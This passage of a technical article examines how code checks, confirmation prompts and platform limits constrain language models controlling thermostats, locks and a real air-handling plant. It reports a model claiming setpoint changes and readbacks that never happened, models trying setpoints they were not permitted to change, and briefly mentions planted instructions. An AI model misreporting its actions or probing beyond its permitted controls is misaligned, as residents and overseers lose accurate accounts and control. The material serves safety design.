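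The guest also needs to know that the command failed. In Hewitt's assistant, the model writes its spoken explanation together with the proposed change, before the gatekeeper runs. Unless the program replaces that explanation, the guest could hear that the heating is now at 68 when nothing has changed.

**Clipping** to the range limit would silently set the hallway to 24 °C (about 75 °F), 4 °C above the present temperature, which is what the guest asked for. If the program also applied the hallway's change cap, it would choose 22 °C instead. But if the guest noticed the heat and repeated "make it 68", the setpoint would move further from what the guest wanted, to 23 °C, the most that the hourly cap allows.

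Clipping makes more sense when the request is just outside the range, or when the resident wants an extreme. If someone asks for 24.5 °C, 24 °C is a reasonable substitute. If someone asks for the heating "as hot as it goes" and the model sends 35, clipping to the top of the range gives them what they asked for.

Hewitt suggests clipping as a possible addition to the gatekeeper, along with converting text to numbers and matching similar device names. Converting the text "21" to the number 21 doesn't change its meaning, but matching the nonexistent guest room window to the nearest name in the file could open a window in another bedroom.

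**Returning the error** lets the model try to correct the command. The program could report that 68 °C is above the maximum, and the model might then interpret the guest's 68 as Fahrenheit and send 20 °C. It might instead send 24 °C. Any new call has to pass the same checks, so even a poor correction stays within the limits.

Some of Hewitt's other experiments show how this could work. After the model tried to lock a window, Hewitt added the sentence "the window can only be closed", and the model changed the setting to "closed". A correction about a washing machine was less successful. The model had sent "running", which isn't one of the machine's options. After the correction "put the state to on", it sent "on" together with "pause". Both values are permitted, but the machine would have stayed paused. These were selected examples, and a person who knew the right answer wrote the corrections,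 so the examples can't show how often automatic error messages would succeed.

Each correction also takes time. In Hewitt's earlier tests on the same home, the larger model took an average of 0.64 seconds to respond, so ten attempts would take more than six seconds. Hewitt warns that returning errors could cause loops, and a limit of one or two retries would prevent this.

The wording of the error probably affects what the model does next. The gatekeeper's message about the air conditioning gives the rejected number, 95, and the permitted range, 14 to 35. A similar message about the hallway might lead the model to choose 24, the nearest permitted value. A better message might be "68 °C is above the 24 °C limit. The setpoint is still 20 °C. Check whether the request was in Fahrenheit."

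A fallback could use the household's schedule. If the schedule sets the hallway to 19 °C at that hour, the call for 68 would lower the setpoint by a degree, which is a strange response to a guest who asked for a particular temperature.

Fallbacks are more useful when doing nothing could be harmful. In the experiments by Østensen and colleagues, a model set a heater's power every minute. If the model sent an unusable number while the heater was at full power, leaving the setting alone would keep heating the box for another minute, so turning the heater off would be safer. A thermostat rarely needs a fallback, because its own controller turns the heating off at the existing setpoint.

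| Response to the call for 68 °C | New setpoint | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 20 °C | The guest may not know that the command failed |
| Clip to the range only | 24 °C | The hallway gets much warmer than the guest wanted |
| Clip to all three hallway limits | 22 °C | Repeating the request raises the setpoint again |
| Return the error to the model | 20 °C, until the model sends a permitted value | The correction may be wrong, and it takes time |
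| Fall back on the schedule | 19 °C | Nobody asked for this temperature |

For the hallway, the best combination is probably to reject the call, return a clear error and allow one retry. The program could still clip a value that misses the range by half a degree, as long as it tells the resident.

### Home Assistant's checks

An owner who doesn't want to write a gatekeeper still gets some protection from the platform. Since version 2024.8, Home Assistant has checked temperatures itself instead of leaving that to its integrations, the software that connects it to particular devices. Each integration now only has to declare its limits.

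The check depends on those declarations being right. Home Assistant warns developers that incorrect limits could prevent users from choosing a suitable temperature, and that integrations for devices that support both Celsius and Fahrenheit have to convert the limits. For example, a heating range of 7 to 30 °C is roughly 45 to 86 °F. If an integration declared limits of 45 and 86 for a thermostat using Celsius, the platform would refuse 20 °C and accept 68 °C.

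Faulty limits do occur on other platforms. In *Virtual Thermostat*, a thread on the forum for Samsung's SmartThings platform, a user reports that the accepted range of a simulated thermostat came back as "[object Object]", a common sign of a programming error. The user changed the setpoint with a command-line tool, but the app still showed it as out of range and didn't let the user adjust it.

Home Assistant's *Additional validation in Climate set temperature* describes two more checks added in version 2024.10. The platform now refuses a single target temperature, or a pair of high and low targets, if the thermostat doesn't support that type of target. It also refuses a low target that is above the high one, but this doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between them.

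These checks limit the setpoint but don't compare it with the previous one, so a jump from 7 to 30 °C would pass if both are within the declared range. The platform's other main protection is that a model with the standard tools can't set a thermostat that the owner hasn't exposed to the voice assistant.

Home Assistant also lets developers label each tool to show whether it only reads information, whether it can change or remove something that already exists, and whether repeating a call has any further effect. A tool with no labels gets the most cautious description. The labels help the model decide when to call a tool, but they don't block the call, so they are closer to an instruction in the prompt than to a limit.

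Home Assistant lets a tool's developer write the error message that the model receives, so an owner who writes a custom tool for the hallway could mention Fahrenheit in that message.

### Google's and Amazon's error codes

Google and Amazon leave much of the checking to the company that makes the thermostat. On Google's platform, that company's service declares a temperature range when it registers the device (15 to 30 °C for Google's sample thermostat). When a command arrives, the service either carries it out or returns an error code, such as "valueOutOfRange" or, if somebody has locked the thermostat to a particular range, "lockedToRange".

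Google's format has one temperature range for the whole device, though heating and cooling often need different limits. A thermostat with Matter's default limits, 7 to 30 °C for heating and 16 to 32 °C for cooling, would have to declare 7 to 32 °C to cover both. A request to heat to 31 °C would fall within the declared range, so only the manufacturer's own code could reject it. A separate setting gives the minimum gap between the heating and cooling setpoints, and setpoints closer than that produce the error "rangeTooClose".

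None of these settings limits the size of a temperature change. Google's documentation gives no maximum number of degrees for a relative command. The manufacturer can return "valueOutOfRange" if the resulting temperature is too high, but a 10-degree increase is acceptable if the result is within the range.

Alexa's errors are similar. Amazon's *Alexa.ThermostatController.ErrorResponse Interface 3* gives an example in which someone requests −15 °C and the manufacturer's service replies that the permitted range is 15 to 30 °C. The service can also report that two setpoints are too close together, optionally including the minimum gap, or refuse a value because it could damage the appliance.

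Alexa tells the customer the type of error but not the manufacturer's written message, so the customer would never hear a message such as "Did you mean 68 °F?" Amazon last updated its page on this behavior in November 2023, so Alexa+ may handle errors differently.

### Limits inside a Matter thermostat

A Matter thermostat checks setpoints itself, so its limits still apply even if a model controls it through a different app or platform. The specification text reproduced in Matter.js requires a thermostat to return an error when a program tries to write a setpoint outside its limits. With the default heating maximum of 30 °C, a request for 68 °C fails and the old setpoint remains.

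Project CHIP's *thermostat server*, open-source code for a Matter thermostat, rejects an out-of-range setpoint that a program writes directly. It also contains functions that clip a setpoint to the nearest limit. One of these would change 68 °C to 30 °C. A developer therefore needs to know which code will handle a command before relying on the thermostat to reject it.

The code stores temperatures in hundredths of a degree, so 20 °C is 2000. If a program sends 20 without converting it, the code reads it as 0.2 °C. The default minimum of 7 °C catches that mistake.

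A thermostat can also change a value it receives and still report success. Its calibration offset, for example, corrects the measured temperature if the sensor reads too high or too low. If a program sends an offset outside the supported range, Matter.js specifies that the thermostat must use the nearest limit and return "SUCCESS". A model that relied on this reply would have the wrong value, so the program should read the setting back.

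Changing the calibration offset can also undermine the temperature limit. Suppose the setpoint is at the owner's maximum of 24 °C and a model changes the offset to −2.5 °C. The thermostat then reads 24 °C when the room is at 26.5 °C, so it heats the room to 2.5 °C above the maximum even though the setpoint stays within its permitted range.

If the hallway thermostat is set to 24 °C and the owner lowers the maximum to 22 °C, the thermostat reduces the setpoint to 22 °C. But the maximum is also a setting, and a model that could raise it could undo that protection, at least up to the manufacturer's limit. The simplest defence is to give the model no tool for changing the limits or the calibration offset. Hewitt's gatekeeper would block both changes by default, because its file lists only "on", "off" and a temperature for the heating.

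Matter thermostats can record the size of the last change, but the thermostat rules in Matter.js don't cap it. According to the Matter Handbook, version 1.6 of the standard lets devices report their operating limits more consistently. That should help a validation layer read the right range from each device instead of relying on someone to enter it.

### Gateways with the owner's own limits

A gateway is a service that passes commands from an AI assistant to other software and can check them on the way. Civic offers one for Home Assistant with 15 optional rules for home devices. The owner can set a maximum and minimum temperature, restrict climate control to certain rooms, and limit the brightness of lights. Other rules can stop the assistant from using the general on and off commands to operate locks, doors, garages and gates.

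If its limits were set to 16 and 24 °C, the gateway would block a call for 27 °C, which a Matter thermostat with default settings would accept. Civic's list has no rule limiting how much a call can change the temperature setting, so a call that raised the hallway thermostat from 16 to 24 °C would pass. All 15 rules apply to the request before it runs, so they don't confirm what the thermostat did afterwards.

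The minimum temperature has the same gap as Hewitt's. A model that can't set the hallway to 10 °C may still be able to turn off the hallway thermostat, because the rule against turning off critical devices covers locks and doors but not heating. The owner could forbid the model to turn off anything in the hallway, but then it couldn't turn off the light there either.

The checks compare as follows:

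| Check | Limits the value? | Limits the change? | Limits access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt's gatekeeper | Yes, from a handwritten file | No | Yes, to listed devices and attributes |
| Home Assistant | Yes, from the integration's declared limits | No | Yes, to devices the owner has exposed |
| Google's thermostat interface | Yes, if the manufacturer's service enforces the range | No | Not through these error codes |
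| Amazon's thermostat interface | Yes, if the manufacturer's service enforces the range | No | Not through these error codes |
| Matter thermostat | Yes, from the manufacturer's and owner's limits | No, but it can record the change | Not through the setpoint limits |
| Civic's gateway | Yes, from the owner's settings | No | Yes, by room, floor or type of device |

An owner can use several of these checks at once, since a command has to pass every check on its route. For the hallway, a Matter thermostat with default limits would stop a setting of 68 °C, and an owner's maximum in the gateway would also stop 27 °C. To stop a jump from 20 to 24 °C, the owner would need to add a limit on the size of each change, for example in a custom tool or a program like Hewitt's. The gateway protects the thermostat only if the assistant has no direct connection to Home Assistant, because commands sent that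 way would skip the owner's limits.

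## Asking the user before acting

A fixed check can't tell whether the resident wants 23 °C or the model chose it by mistake. The resident can, so an assistant can ask before it acts. It has to choose its questions carefully, because asking about everything would make it slower than setting the thermostat by hand.

### Clarifying and confirming

A model asks a clarifying question to get information missing from the request. If a resident with several thermostats says "make it warmer," the model might ask which room they mean, or how warm it should be. It asks before writing a command, then uses the answer to write one.

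A confirmation step comes after the model has written a complete command, such as setting the hallway to 23 °C. The code holds the command until somebody approves or rejects it.

Usually only the model can detect that a request is unclear, so clarifying questions depend on its judgement. Ordinary code can trigger a confirmation step, because it only has to compare the finished command with a rule.

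### What should trigger a question

An assistant should ask the user for missing information only if it can't find the answer itself. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bedroom with two lamps. If one is already on, "turn on the lamp" must mean the other, so the assistant should act without asking. If both are off, it should ask which one.

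A command can also need the user's approval when its value crosses a threshold called a soft limit. The hallway thermostat's owner could make the 2 °C change cap soft and keep the hourly cap and the range as hard limits, which approval can't override. With the setpoint at 20 °C, a call for 22 °C would then run at once, and a call for 23 °C would need approval. A call for 24 °C would still fail because of the hourly cap, and a call for 68 °C would fail because of the range.

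Rejecting a thermostat setting of 68 °C is better than asking the user to confirm it, because a guest who is thinking in Fahrenheit might hear "Set the hallway to 68 degrees?" and say yes.

For some devices, such as door locks, the model should ask the user first whatever the requested setting, because even a permitted setting such as "unlocked" can be dangerous. The rule for when to ask has to name the device and the action, and it can be stricter about unlocking than locking.

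### A confirmation step from start to finish

Suppose the hallway is set to 20 °C, a resident says "it's freezing in here", and the model writes a call for 23 °C. With the soft change cap, the code could handle it like this:

1. The code holds the command. It stores the device, the new value, the present setpoint and the time, and sends nothing to the thermostat.
2. The code builds a question from the stored values: "Change the hallway thermostat from 20 to 23 °C?"
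3. The resident answers. "Yes" approves this command only. "No, 22" cancels it and starts a new request, which has to pass all the checks again.
4. After a yes, the code reads the thermostat again and repeats the checks against the hard limits.
5. If nothing relevant has changed, the code sends the stored command once and reads back the result. If the resident says no, or doesn't answer within perhaps 30 seconds, the command lapses and the thermostat stays at 20 °C.

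A second reading of the setpoint is necessary because it can change before the resident answers. If the resident is asked to approve a rise from 20 °C to 23 °C, and someone turns the dial down to 18 °C before the resident says yes, the command would raise the setpoint by 5 °C instead of the approved 3 °C. The code should then drop the command or ask again with the new figures.

The resident's answer should go directly to the code rather than through the model, which could mistake "yes, I'm cold, but leave it" for approval. For the same reason, the model should have no tool that approves a held command.

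### Where the words of the question come from

The code should write the question from the command awaiting approval, because a model can describe a command incorrectly. A few of the spoken replies in Hewitt's tests did so, and there is no reason to expect a model's questions to be more accurate.

If Hewitt's model had asked "Shall I secure the house?" before it unlocked the garage, most people would have said yes. A question built from the actual command, "Lock the front door and unlock the garage door?", would have made the mistake obvious. Confirmation also guards against instructions that an outsider has planted in a message the assistant reads, because the question shows the user a command that nobody in the house requested.

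Before asking the resident to approve a command, the code should look up the device's name and convert the temperature to the unit the device displays. Google's sample thermostat, for example, has the identifier "123" and displays Fahrenheit, but its commands are in Celsius. A question copied straight from a sample command would be "Set 123 to 22?" instead of one that names the thermostat and gives the temperature as roughly 72 °F.

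### Google's yes/no and PIN checks

Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes a confirmation step for devices that work with Google Assistant, the voice assistant that Gemini is replacing. The two types of check are a spoken yes or no and a PIN. On a device with a screen, the user can answer on the screen instead.

The device maker's service controls when Assistant prompts the user. It can respond to a command with the error "challengeNeeded" instead of carrying it out. Assistant then prompts the user and resends the command with the answer. The service checks the answer and either carries out the command or refuses it.

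Google gives two examples of yes/no questions, one much better than the other. In the better one, a user asks for an air conditioner's heat mode without mentioning a temperature. The service reports that the setpoint would be 28 degrees, and Assistant includes that number in the question, so the user learns about an effect they might not have expected. In the other, the command sets a living room light to 12% brightness, but Assistant only asks whether the user is sure about dimming it, so someone who expected 50% would probably say yes.

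Even the better example has a weakness, because the repeated command contains the heat mode and the user's yes but not the 28 degrees. If someone changes the stored temperature before the user answers, the service has to detect the change itself.

Google requires a PIN for these actions:

- unlocking a lock
- opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window
- disarming an alarm
- turning a camera on or off
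- restarting, updating or controlling a router or home network.

The only temperature rule requires a yes/no confirmation for air conditioners in Japan. Elsewhere, the device maker can choose whether to ask, and the service can decide separately for each command. Google suggests that a service might ask before opening a door only when the owner's electronic key isn't nearby. A thermostat maker could similarly ask only about settings above 24 °C, or about large changes.

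Google advises against yes/no questions for security devices because someone can answer yes without knowing a PIN. If the user gives a wrong PIN, Assistant asks again. After too many failures, the service can send the user to the device maker's app.

### What Gemini may do with locks and garage doors

Gemini has a stricter rule for many of these devices. According to Google's help page, the Gemini phone app can't unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN. The app opens Google Home or links to it, and the user operates the lock there instead of approving an action by Gemini.

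The restrictions have loosened since 2024, though not for unlocking. Willison (2024), in *1st November 2024*, quotes Google's early wording, which listed gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors among the devices with blocked actions. T3 reported early on that Gemini couldn't show camera video or run routines, which are stored sequences of actions. The Gemini app can now run routines on Android, skipping any steps it doesn't support. On home speakers and displays, Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes requests to show the backyard camera and lock all the doors.

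| Action | When the feature was new | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Blocked | Blocked in the Gemini app |
| Security actions that need a PIN | Blocked | Blocked in the Gemini app |
| Lock a door | Locks on the list of restricted devices | On Google's list for Gemini for Home, but not available with every lock |
| Show a camera's video | Not available | Available on smart displays |
| Run a routine | Not available | Available on Android, except for unsupported steps |

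Support for locking depends on the product. The smart lock maker Nuki tells customers they currently cannot lock or unlock its products by voice through Google Home. It blames the switch to Gemini and the limitation on actions that need a PIN.

This limit has taken away a feature that some people used. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's forum, ElPell asked about opening a garage door with Gemini on a Pixel Watch. A Google community specialist suggested using the Home app or switching the watch back to Google Assistant, which still supported such actions. Households that have moved their speakers to Gemini can't switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

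Gemini is permitted to control thermostats. Google suggests asking it to set the air conditioning to a good temperature for sleeping, which leaves the model to choose the temperature. On the same page, Google warns, as it did in 2024, that home controls are for convenience, not safety, and advises people not to rely on Gemini where a device's failure to start or stop could hurt someone.

### Alexa, Siri and the Model Context Protocol

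Amazon and Apple also focus their checks on locks. Alexa has traditionally asked for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door, and Siri on an iPhone requires the owner to unlock the phone first. Neither normally asks before changing a thermostat by a few degrees.

The 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools of all kinds, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The second recommendation is consistent with building the confirmation question from the held command. Neither is required, so an application can follow the standard and still change a thermostat without asking.

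### Do models ask when they should?

Current models are fairly good at handling unclear requests, but they differ in which mistakes they make. *SMH-Bench* told every model to act if the context pointed to a single suitable action, and to ask if there were several reasonable interpretations or an essential detail was missing. Its 150 ambiguous requests were complaints such as "the room is too dark", plans such as "I am going to rest for a while", and commands with a detail missing. For example, one user wanted the oven to heat up lunch but didn't say for how long. The right response was to ask, and then to start the oven for the five minutes the user requested.

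GPT-5 judged whether each clarifying question was reasonable. A question failed if it was too general or if it asked for something the user had already specified. Human experts agreed with GPT-5 98% of the time in a sample of 200 judgements on written answers.

The benchmark also counted two opposite errors in its single-answer condition:

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
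|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

All four models had the same instructions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards acting, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned towards asking. The benchmark gives needless questions and wrong guesses equal weight. A household might prefer GPT-5.4's tendency to ask, because a needless question takes a few seconds while a wrong guess can change the temperature of a room for hours.

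The size of the home affects some models more than others. With tools to look up devices, DeepSeek-V3.2 handled 98.7% of ambiguous requests correctly in small homes and 63.3% in the home with 135 devices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.3% in both. The largest home had only 30 such requests, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Asking a good question doesn't guarantee a good result. In one *SMH-Bench* task, the user answered a question by saying that a reception room should feel warm and welcoming, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The model then used six of its ten tool calls to inspect lights one at a time, and had adjusted only one light when it reached the limit.

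### Fewer questions without more mistakes

Jin and colleagues tried to reduce needless questions by having the model compare each request with the current state of the home before planning actions. They tested their assistant against the one Rivkin and colleagues built on 50 tasks, running both on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Their assistant completed 71.43% of clear requests without an unnecessary question, up from 42.86% for the earlier one. On ambiguous requests, both asked correctly 75% of the time.

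The new method asked fewer unnecessary questions without becoming less reliable at asking necessary ones. But it still mishandled a quarter of the ambiguous requests, and 50 tasks are too few to detect small differences.

In a separate test on HomeBench, Jin and colleagues found that making a model more careful also made it less successful at valid requests. They compared their method with ordinary prompting on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Their method raised correct rejections of impossible single-device requests from 14.07% to 87.04%, but lowered success on valid single-device requests from 66.96% to 50.40%.

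When a request is impossible, asking the user what they meant can be better than refusing. In one case, a user asked to set the dehumidifiers in the store room to 0, but the home had no such device there. The older assistant changed the dehumidifier in the study instead, while the new method refused. Asking "Did you mean the one in the study?" would require one more reply from the user but could give them what they wanted.

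Google (2026) reports that an update on 28 April made Gemini for Home better at telling a new command from a follow-up, which reduces unnecessary questions. It also reports that an update on 27 May made Gemini's response to requests such as "a little warmer" more consistent. The release notes don't include error rates for either change.

### Authorise, defer or reject

Robots raise the same problem with higher stakes. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built SafeGate, which decides whether a robot should carry out a spoken or written command. A language model first lists the possible hazards and any missing facts about the task, the surroundings and the person. Fixed rules then choose one of three outcomes:

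- SafeGate rejects the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- It defers to a person if an essential fact is missing, if it is unsure about a severe hazard, or if its library has no safety rule for a hazard.
- Otherwise, it authorises the command and attaches conditions that the robot must meet while it works.

The researchers compared SafeGate with two ordinary language models and two systems that check commands against safety constraints but can't ask questions. The test had 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous:

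| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Can't defer | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't defer | Can't defer |

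SafeGate let through most of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. But it asked the user about only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, which the test's designers had labelled as needing a question. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate could resolve some of the others by reasoning, but they accept that its handling of ambiguous commands needs more work.

GPT-4o alone had the opposite problem, asking about nearly every ambiguous command but also about almost half of the safe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about safe commands more often than ambiguous ones, so its questions were almost no help in identifying which commands were ambiguous. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably do better.

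SafeGate's fixed rules also depend on the language model's list. If the model doesn't detect that a fact is missing, the gap won't cause the rules to defer. A soft limit on a thermostat avoids this weakness because the code compares two numbers and doesn't need the model to detect its own uncertainty.

### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation step only helps if the person pays attention to it, and people often don't. In a 2012 study of Android users, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. In the online survey, 3% of respondents could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

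More recent figures come from programming agents, which ask before they run commands on a computer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those commands may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users approved without reading. Measuring their attention would require knowing how many of the bad commands they approved. Still, someone who approves more than nine prompts in ten can easily fall into the habit of approving them all.

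Many people eventually turn the prompts off. Another Anthropic study from 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining an agent to a restricted part of the computer, where most commands could do little harm, cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Hard limits on a thermostat can also reduce prompts. If no command can take the hallway outside 16 to 24 °C, the assistant can make small changes without asking and check with the user only about unusual ones.

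Programmers at a screen may not behave like a family talking to a smart speaker, so these percentages don't transfer directly to homes. A spoken question is harder to skim than a dialog box, but it is easy to answer while thinking about something else.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple calculation can help an owner decide when the assistant should ask. If p is the chance that a command is wrong, H the harm it would do and c the cost of the interruption, the assistant should ask when:

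p × H > c

The harm and the cost need the same unit, and seconds of the household's time will do. Suppose a wrong setting would cost ten minutes of discomfort and correction, or 600 seconds, and a question costs 5 seconds:

| Chance of error | Expected harm | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 seconds | 5 seconds | Ask |
| 0.5% | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | Act |

The break-even point is 5/600, or about 0.8%.

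Whether the model should ask first depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose answering a question takes the user about 5 seconds. If the model sets the hallway to 22 °C when the resident wanted 21 °C, correcting it might take 20 seconds, so asking is worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the owner considers an unwanted garage opening as bad as losing ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, asking is worthwhile even if the model is wrong only once in 7,000 commands. This is a good reason to ask about every unlocking command and very few thermostat changes.

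The rule also works for clarifying questions. Suppose there is a 70% chance that "make it warmer" means the hallway and a 30% chance that it means the bedroom, and that warming the wrong room wastes 20 seconds. Guessing the hallway would waste 6 seconds on average, so a 5-second question is just worth asking. If the chances were 80% and 20%, guessing would waste only 4 seconds on average, and the assistant should guess.

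So far, the calculation assumes that a question always catches the mistake. If the resident notices only a share q of the wrong commands, the condition becomes:

q × p × H > c

If an action has a 2% chance of error and an error does 600 seconds of harm, asking saves an average of 6 seconds per question when the resident catches half the mistakes, so it is still worthwhile. If the resident catches only a third, asking saves 4 seconds, which is less than the time the question takes. Frequent questions may also lower q, the share of mistakes the resident catches, so asking about trivial changes can make questions about serious ones less effective.

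The chance of error is the hardest number to obtain. Asking the model how confident it is, or checking whether it repeats its answer, may not help much. Jin and colleagues found that consistent answers were not enough to judge whether a request was ambiguous in a particular home. The household's history is probably a better guide. If residents quickly reversed 3 of the last 100 increases of more than 2 °C, the owner could start by assuming a 3% error rate for that kind of command and adjust it as records accumulate. How often such a rule would interrupt reasonable requests depends on where the owner sets the soft limit.

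## Trials on heating, cooling and other equipment

Hewitt's home trial had no real heating, so it couldn't test how limits work on equipment that takes hours to respond. Researchers in South Korea have tested most of the limits described so far on a working air-handling plant. Other teams have tried simpler checks on a simulated office, a phone and some small heaters.

### The Korean plant

Joo and Kim let language models change settings on a plant that supplies dry air to a test chamber. Factories use similar plants for rooms that have to stay very dry. Several research groups use this one every day. Its equipment is commercial and includes a rotor that absorbs moisture, a chiller, a humidifier and four 2.5 kW electric heaters. An ordinary industrial controller runs the machines, much as a thermostat runs a boiler, so the models only had to choose setpoints.

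Every command went through the same code, called the safety layer, which made these checks in order:

1. The setpoint must be one that the model may change in this run.
2. The value must be within the permitted range.
3. No person may have changed a setting recently.
4. The change must satisfy the plant's limits for automatic changes, which cover the absolute value, the size of one change, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the last change.

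If a command passed, the code wrote the new value, read it back and logged it. It also logged every rejection.

In one task, the models had to make the chamber's air slightly less dry by raising its dew point, the temperature at which its moisture starts to condense. In the other, they had to warm the chamber.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C |
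| Setpoint the model could change | Humidity, from 3% to 7% | Supply-air temperature, from 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 | 4 |
| Time taken after the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, did both tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did some of the dew-point runs. Every ten minutes, a program prompted the model to continue. The models were given the goal but had to infer from the rejections which setpoint they could change and what its limits were.

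### What the safety layer rejected

The safety layer received 61 commands in the 14 runs and rejected 25 of them, or 41%:

| Reason | Commands rejected |
|---|---|
| The model may not change that setpoint | 15 |
| The total change exceeds the cumulative cap | 9 |
| The single change is too large | 1 |
| The value is out of range | 0 |
| A person has changed a setting recently | 0 |

Nobody else changed a setting during the runs, so the runs did not test the check for recent human changes. The range check never triggered, which fits Hewitt's finding that out-of-range numbers are rare. However, the permitted range for the supply air was 6 °C wide and the cumulative cap was 3 °C, so a model that raised the setpoint gradually would usually reach the cap first.

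Many of the 15 commands for forbidden setpoints were reasonable. Eleven were for the chilled water, which the plant's own guidance advises adjusting together with the supply air. The other four were for the moisture-absorbing rotor and the fan. Joo and Kim conclude that a model tries every setpoint that it connects to the goal from what it knows about the plant. A home assistant that knew a lot about heating might similarly respond to a chilly hallway by raising the boiler's water temperature. A list of permitted settings would prevent this, but a range check might not, since the new temperature could be well within the boiler's range.

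Models that knew their limits would probably have sent fewer forbidden commands, so the 41% is not an error rate. A rejection could also help a model. One night, the code rejected a model's attempt to change the rotor's setpoint. Ten seconds later, the model raised the humidity setpoint to 6% instead, and the dew point reached its target.

The trial had no runs without the safety layer, so it can't show what the 25 rejected commands would have done. Some might have damaged an experiment, and others might have reached the target sooner. Fourteen runs on one plant are also too few to estimate how often such a system would fail. The code did work as intended on real equipment. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the safety layer, and the program restored the original setting after each run.

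### A cap that was too tight for the task

The temperature task shows how a limit can obstruct a legitimate request. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint. Under the cumulative cap of 3 °C, the most the model could warm the chamber was therefore:

3 × 0.15 = 0.45 °C, or 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 °C

Joo and Kim put the figure at about 0.5 °C, slightly less than the 0.6 °C they asked for. A rise of 0.6 °C would take 3 to 4 °C of extra supply-air temperature. The 6 °C range could allow that, but the cap would usually prevent it. The task was still possible because the target band started at 0.3 °C, which takes only 1.5 to 2 °C extra.

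In one run, the model reached the cap and kept requesting more warming. The program ended the run after five consecutive rejections. The model should have waited, because the chamber responds slowly and most of the warming from the earlier commands was probably still to come. A more helpful rejection message might be "You have used all 3 °C of the permitted change. The chamber will keep warming for several hours."

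The successful temperature runs are a little puzzling. With the chamber's three-hour time constant, only about 28% of the warming should appear in the first hour. Even a full 3 °C increase at the start should then have warmed the chamber by less than 0.2 °C:

3 × 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.17 °C

Yet four runs reached the target band, at least 0.3 °C above the starting temperature, in about an hour. The chamber may already have been warming, or it may respond faster at first than a single time constant suggests. The two unsuccessful runs started on weekdays, when daytime experiments had left the chamber warmer than its resting temperature, so it probably tended to cool. Comparison runs with an unchanged setpoint would have shown how much of the warming the models caused.

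### Reports of changes that never happened

In one of the two unsuccessful runs, the model sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, and for four of them it gave values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not changed and attributed this to the plant.

In at least four runs, including this one, the model reported changes it had not made. No limit can prevent this, because the model sends no command for the code to check. At home, an assistant could tell a resident that it had turned the heating down for the night but leave it at 22 °C. A program can avoid this by writing the confirmation from its own log, so that it announces a change only after reading the new value from the thermostat.

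Joo and Kim also had two judge models compare each factual claim a model made with the evidence it had at that point. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's claims were unsupported, compared with 4% to 19% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol read data from the plant every time it responded, while GLM-5.2 often described the plant without calling a tool. One of the judges was GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have favoured its own runs, but the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave very similar scores.

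In two runs with GLM-5.2, the program put the current readings in every prompt and asked again if the model answered without making a tool call. In these runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures. The two runs were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

### A simulated office with a fallback

*ThermoLLM* used simpler limits but tested them over many more decisions. A language model chose the setpoints for a simulated five-zone office, and the code accepted heating setpoints from 12 to 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints from 23.25 to 30 °C. The heating setpoint also had to be below the cooling setpoint.

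The code required no minimum gap between the heating and cooling setpoints, so it would accept 23.2 °C for heating and 23.3 °C for cooling. It also didn't limit how much a setpoint could change at once, so the heating setpoint could jump from 12 to 23.25 °C in one step.

If the model's answer was incomplete or broke a rule, the code discarded the whole answer without asking the model to try again, and used preset rules to choose the setpoints for the next 15 minutes. It would also have used the preset rules if the connection to the model had failed, but this never happened in the tests. The next prompt included the setpoints the code had used, so the model didn't plan from settings that had never applied.

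The code needed the fallback for only 0.0744% of decisions. At four decisions an hour, that is about one every two weeks:

7 × 24 × 4 × 0.000744 = 0.5 per week

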